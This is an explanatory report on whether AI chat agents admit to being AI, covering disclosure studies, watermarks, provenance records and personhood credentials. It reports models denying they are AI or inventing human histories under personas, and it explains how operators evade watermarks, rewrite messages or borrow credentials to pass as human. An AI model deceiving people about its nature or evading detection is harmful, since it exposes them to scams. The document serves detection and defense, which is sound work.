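This rule still allows a lot of deception. A model is allowed to answer "How many cats do you have?" in character, because the question only implies that the partner is human. In *RealityTest*, similar personal questions, such as "Are you married?", made up 18% of the messages people wrote to find out what they were talking to.

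Gausen and colleagues tested how often models already disclose that they are AI. They asked six text models 20 versions of the identity question under 35 sets of instructions, ten times each, for a total of 7,000 cases per model. They also asked two of the models the questions aloud in six synthetic voices, for 42,000 cases per model. Each case was a single question in English with no earlier conversation. Only a clear statement counted as disclosure, so an evasive answer such as "That's kinda deep for me" counted as a failure.

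*RealityTest* later studied a similar question using direct queries that people had written or spoken in five languages. The table compares the results, but its right-hand column covers only the three text models and three speech models that had most often disclosed being AI in an earlier round.

| Instructions to the model | Text models tested by Gausen and colleagues | Best models in *RealityTest* |
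|---|---|---|
| No character | Almost 100% for most | 75–91% |
| A role or character | Under 50% for most | 52–78% |
| A character it must never drop | Lower still | Lower still |
| An order to hide that it is an AI | Under 1.5% for all | 3–27% |

Hume's EVI disclosed that it was an AI much less often than the other models, even without a character to play. A 200-word character description lowered disclosure more than a one-line description did, although neither mentioned AI.

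Gressel and colleagues ran a smaller test with the persona from their week-long WhatsApp study. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 five questions, 20 times each, including one with the claim that deceiving people with AI is unethical. The models did not disclose that they were AI in any of the 300 answers. The persona's instructions had told them to conceal this, so the test shows that they followed instructions to deceive, but not whether they would deceive anyone unprompted. This result fits the bottom row of the table.

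Models may also fail to disclose that they are AI even when nobody has told them to hide it. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked sixteen open-weight models four questions, such as how they had acquired their knowledge. Models with no assigned profession mentioned being an AI in at least 99.8% of answers, but models playing a professional did so in only 36.2%. Some that played a neurosurgeon described going to medical school.

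In a separate experiment with the neurosurgeon persona, Diep found that telling the models to be honest in general raised the rate at which they disclosed being AI only from 22.7% to 26.2%. Telling them to be honest if someone asked about their true nature raised it to 66.6%. A business that doesn't want to deceive anyone can therefore make disclosure much more likely by adding one specific sentence to the model's instructions.

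Newer models aren't always more likely to disclose that they are AI. In *RealityTest*, which covered 17 text models, OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed this in 13% of cases and its newer GPT-5.1 in 86%. But Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed it in 92% and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.6 in only 66%. Google's models were among the lowest. Opus 4.6 disclosed it almost 90% of the time when it wasn't given a role to play, and less than 5% of the time after a one-sentence instruction to hide it. Some models released since these tests may do better.

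The wording of a question affected the answer more than the choice of model did, so it may help to rephrase the question after an evasive reply. Longer conversations had no consistent effect. After 20 turns, the same model might disclose that it was an AI much more often in one scenario and much less often in another.

Gausen and colleagues suggest four main remedies, which developers already use for other kinds of safety:

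- Reward the model during training for honest answers about its identity.
- Add this kind of honesty to the written principles that the model learns to follow.
- Train the model on attempts to make it hide what it is, so that it treats its character as adjustable and disclosure as fixed.
- Attach a filter that recognises questions about identity and blocks evasive answers.

The researchers also tried adding an instruction to always disclose, but disclosure stayed below 25% when other instructions told the models to hide that they were AI. They considered a universal safe word that would make any model identify itself, but rejected it partly because attackers would know exactly which response to train away.

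Training could help in cases like that of the WhatsApp volunteer who believed the agent's denial. However, operators can retrain open-weight models, and with any model they can add software that changes an honest answer before the recipient sees it. Gausen and colleagues also acknowledge that disclosure can't help people who never think to ask.

Partial success could also make a lie more convincing. Suppose that nine in ten machines admitted to being machines when asked, and that someone thought there was a 10% chance that a stranger was a machine. If the stranger denied it, that person could reasonably lower the estimate to about 1%. That would be a mistake if the stranger was after their money, because scammers would choose the models that lie.

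### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark, the hidden statistical signal that some models add to their output, doesn't require anyone to ask a question. Google's SynthID, for example, now marks text as well as audio. Designs vary, but a simple one works like this:

1. Before the model chooses each word, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red". The division looks random to anyone without the key, and it changes from word to word.
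2. The software slightly raises the probability of every green word. The model still chooses a word that fits, but when several would fit, it chooses a green one more often.
3. To check a text, someone with the key repeats the divisions and counts the green words. Human writing should contain about 50%, and watermarked writing contains more.

Suppose that 60% of the words in watermarked text are green. The table shows how the evidence grows with length.

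| Length | Green words expected with a watermark | Chance that a human writes at least as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 6 | 38% |
| 100 words | 60 | 3% |
| 400 words | 240 | less than 0.01% |

The surplus of green words grows in proportion to the length of the text, while random variation grows only with the square root of the length, so a text four times as long has a signal twice as strong.

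A watermark avoids the weakness of the emoji test, which could wrongly flag a person who shared the machine's habit. Nobody naturally prefers green words, because the key keeps changing which words are green. Evidence from a single persona can therefore accumulate throughout the conversation, although a phrase the persona repeats should count only once.

Short chat messages weaken the signal because they contain few words, and the model has little choice about many of them. If "tomorrow" is almost certain to follow "see you", making it slightly more or less likely has little effect. A checker can get enough words by reading many messages together. The WhatsApp agent's instructions called for messages of 10–30 words, so about 20 of them would supply the 400 words in the table. But the agent's software also added typing mistakes, and each one can spoil the count for the misspelt word and the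 word after it. Having another model rewrite the messages could remove the pattern altogether.

The recipient also needs a way to check for the watermark. Each company would have its own key, and a company that published its key would let anyone evade the watermark. Someone who doubted that a stranger was human would therefore have to submit the stranger's messages to several companies, or use a messaging app that did this for them. As with a detector's flag, a positive result wouldn't rule out a human who had polished every message with a chatbot.

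Operators of open-weight models can avoid watermarking because the watermark is usually not part of the model but added by the software that picks each word, which they run themselves. Adler and colleagues note that users of some open-source versions can delete the watermarking step. A developer could try to train the pattern into the model, but an operator could then retrain the model to remove it.

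A provenance record describes where a file came from and how it was edited. Under the C2PA standard, the record is attached to the file and has a cryptographic signature, so a checker can detect tampering. This suits photos and videos better than chat, because someone who copies a sentence from a chatbot into WhatsApp copies only the characters, without the record.

Records could still help a recipient check the stranger's photos, if the software that made them attached a record and the messaging app preserved it. A missing record would prove little, because many genuine photos have none. Gausen and colleagues consider such tools valuable for checking content afterwards, but doubt that people can use them during a conversation to find out what they are talking to.

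### Proving that a person is behind an account

In 2024, Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which put the burden of proof on people instead of machines. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives them a digital credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have one without revealing their name or anything else about themselves.

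Adler and colleagues based the idea on their claims that AI couldn't pass as a person offline or break advanced cryptography. Both claims are about AI in 2024, and an issuer would have to replace its cryptographic algorithms if anyone, human or AI, found a weakness in them.

The credentials must meet two main requirements. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, so that nobody can collect thousands. The holder also appears under a different pseudonym on each site, so that neither the sites nor the issuer can connect the person's activities, even if they share their records. A site can still recognise a returning holder, which lets it limit each person to one account and keep out anyone it has banned.

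It may seem impossible for an issuer to vouch for somebody without being able to recognise the proof later. Porcelli's design does it with blind signatures, a technique from the 1980s:

1. A person proves to the issuer that they hold a government identity document. The issuer doesn't ask for a name or date of birth.
2. The person's browser generates random numbers, disguises them and sends them to the issuer. The disguise works roughly like multiplying each number by a secret factor.
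3. The issuer signs a limited batch of the disguised numbers without seeing the originals.
4. The browser removes the disguise, much as one would divide by the secret factor. The signatures remain valid for the original numbers, which now serve as tokens.
5. When a website asks for proof, the browser hands over a token. The site checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the token there before.

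The issuer has never seen the number on the token, so it can't tell whose token it was, even if the website shows it.

The largest deployment that Porcelli describes is World, a private project that scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. By its own count, World has verified about 18 million people, or roughly one in 450 worldwide. People in more than 150 countries can download its app, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, but they still have to visit an Orb to prove they are human.

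Cloudflare and Apple already use anonymous tokens under a standard called Privacy Pass, but these verify a device or a solved puzzle, not a person. EU member states must offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. These wallets could provide the identity check in Porcelli's design, but they don't yet enforce a limit per person, so a user can delete one pseudonym, get another, and collect a new batch of tokens each time.

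### Privacy, exclusion and borrowed credentials

Blind signatures protect only part of a person's privacy. A website can still recognise visitors by their network address, and a government that issues credentials would know who had asked for one and how often they came back for more tokens. Adler and colleagues warn that people may speak less freely if they merely fear being traced. Dishonest websites could also ask users to upload an identity document, supposedly to renew a credential.

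A credential can also shut people out. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. A hostile government could deny credentials to its critics, whose posts would then look less trustworthy. Adler and colleagues propose several competing issuers, partly so that no single institution could decide who counts as a person online. But with more issuers, each person could get more credentials, and a single dishonest issuer could give them to machines.

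People can lend or sell their credentials, which is the most serious objection to using credentials to tell whether a chat partner is human. Porcelli accepts that his design can't distinguish a rented token from one that a person uses honestly. The design doesn't try to exclude machines that have a person's permission, and a token proves only that somebody vouched for the visitor. In an earlier system called Idena, people rented out the keys that proved they were human.

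Adler and colleagues reply that limiting credentials reduces the scale of the problem. Someone could still have an AI run a scam from a verified dating account, but with only one profile instead of hundreds. This answer works well for fake reviews or votes, where the number of accounts matters most, but less well for romance scams, because one account can write to many people at once. A dating app would also have to limit how many conversations each verified account can hold, or look for signs such as activity at all hours.

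Criminals may have no trouble finding people to enrol for credentials that prove they are human. Gressel and colleagues report that scam operations already set up profiles with purchased identities, often for $70–$100 each. One division they studied had about 300 staff, many of them there by force. Its managers could make each worker get a credential, then let a language model run the accounts.

Issuers can make credentials harder to lend by regularly checking that the original holder is present. World has a face check that runs on the user's phone, and *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft design that ties the result of a new face match to both the credential and the service requesting it. Regular checks would stop a scammer from buying a credential once and using it indefinitely without the owner's help, but they don't show who writes the messages after each check.

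Some credentials openly verify machines as well as people. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World's October 2026 tools for banks include a way to verify AI agents. Adler and colleagues also saw this as a benefit, because a website could then hold somebody responsible for what an agent does. A "verified human" badge would therefore need to specify whether a person is writing or has only authorised the account.

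### A week of texts from a stranger

Suppose a stranger texts someone for a week, as in the WhatsApp study. The table shows who would have to cooperate for each approach to reveal that the stranger is a machine.

| Approach | Who must cooperate | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers about identity | The model's developer, the operator and the recipient, who has to ask | The machine denies being an AI, as a human would |
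| Watermark | The developer, the operator and whoever holds the key | The messages look like unmarked human writing |
| Provenance record | The makers of the AI tool and the messaging app | The photo or message has no record, like many human ones |
| Personhood credential | An issuer, the messaging app and honest strangers, who have to enrol | Humans without a credential look like machines, and machines with a borrowed one look human |

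The WhatsApp agent ran mainly on a commercial model, so the model's developer could have exposed it with stricter training or a watermark. But the agent's operator could have switched to an open-weight model without the volunteers noticing anything unusual. Such training and watermarks are therefore most useful against businesses that use a commercial model without trying to defeat its safeguards.

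Proof-of-human credentials don't need the cooperation of a machine's operator, but they help identify machines only if almost every human has one. Suppose 10 of 1,000 strangers are machines, and none of the machines has a credential. If 60% of the humans have one, 396 humans don't, and a stranger without a credential has only about a 2.5% chance of being a machine. If 99% of the humans have one, the chance rises to about 50%. So few people now have World's credential that lacking it is almost no evidence that a stranger is a machine.

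Having a credential would be more informative, but only if few machines could borrow one. If scammers borrowed credentials for five of the ten machines, and 99% of humans had their own, about 0.5% of the strangers with a credential would be machines, half the original 1%. The recipient would be only slightly safer, and might be much less careful with a stranger the app had marked as human.
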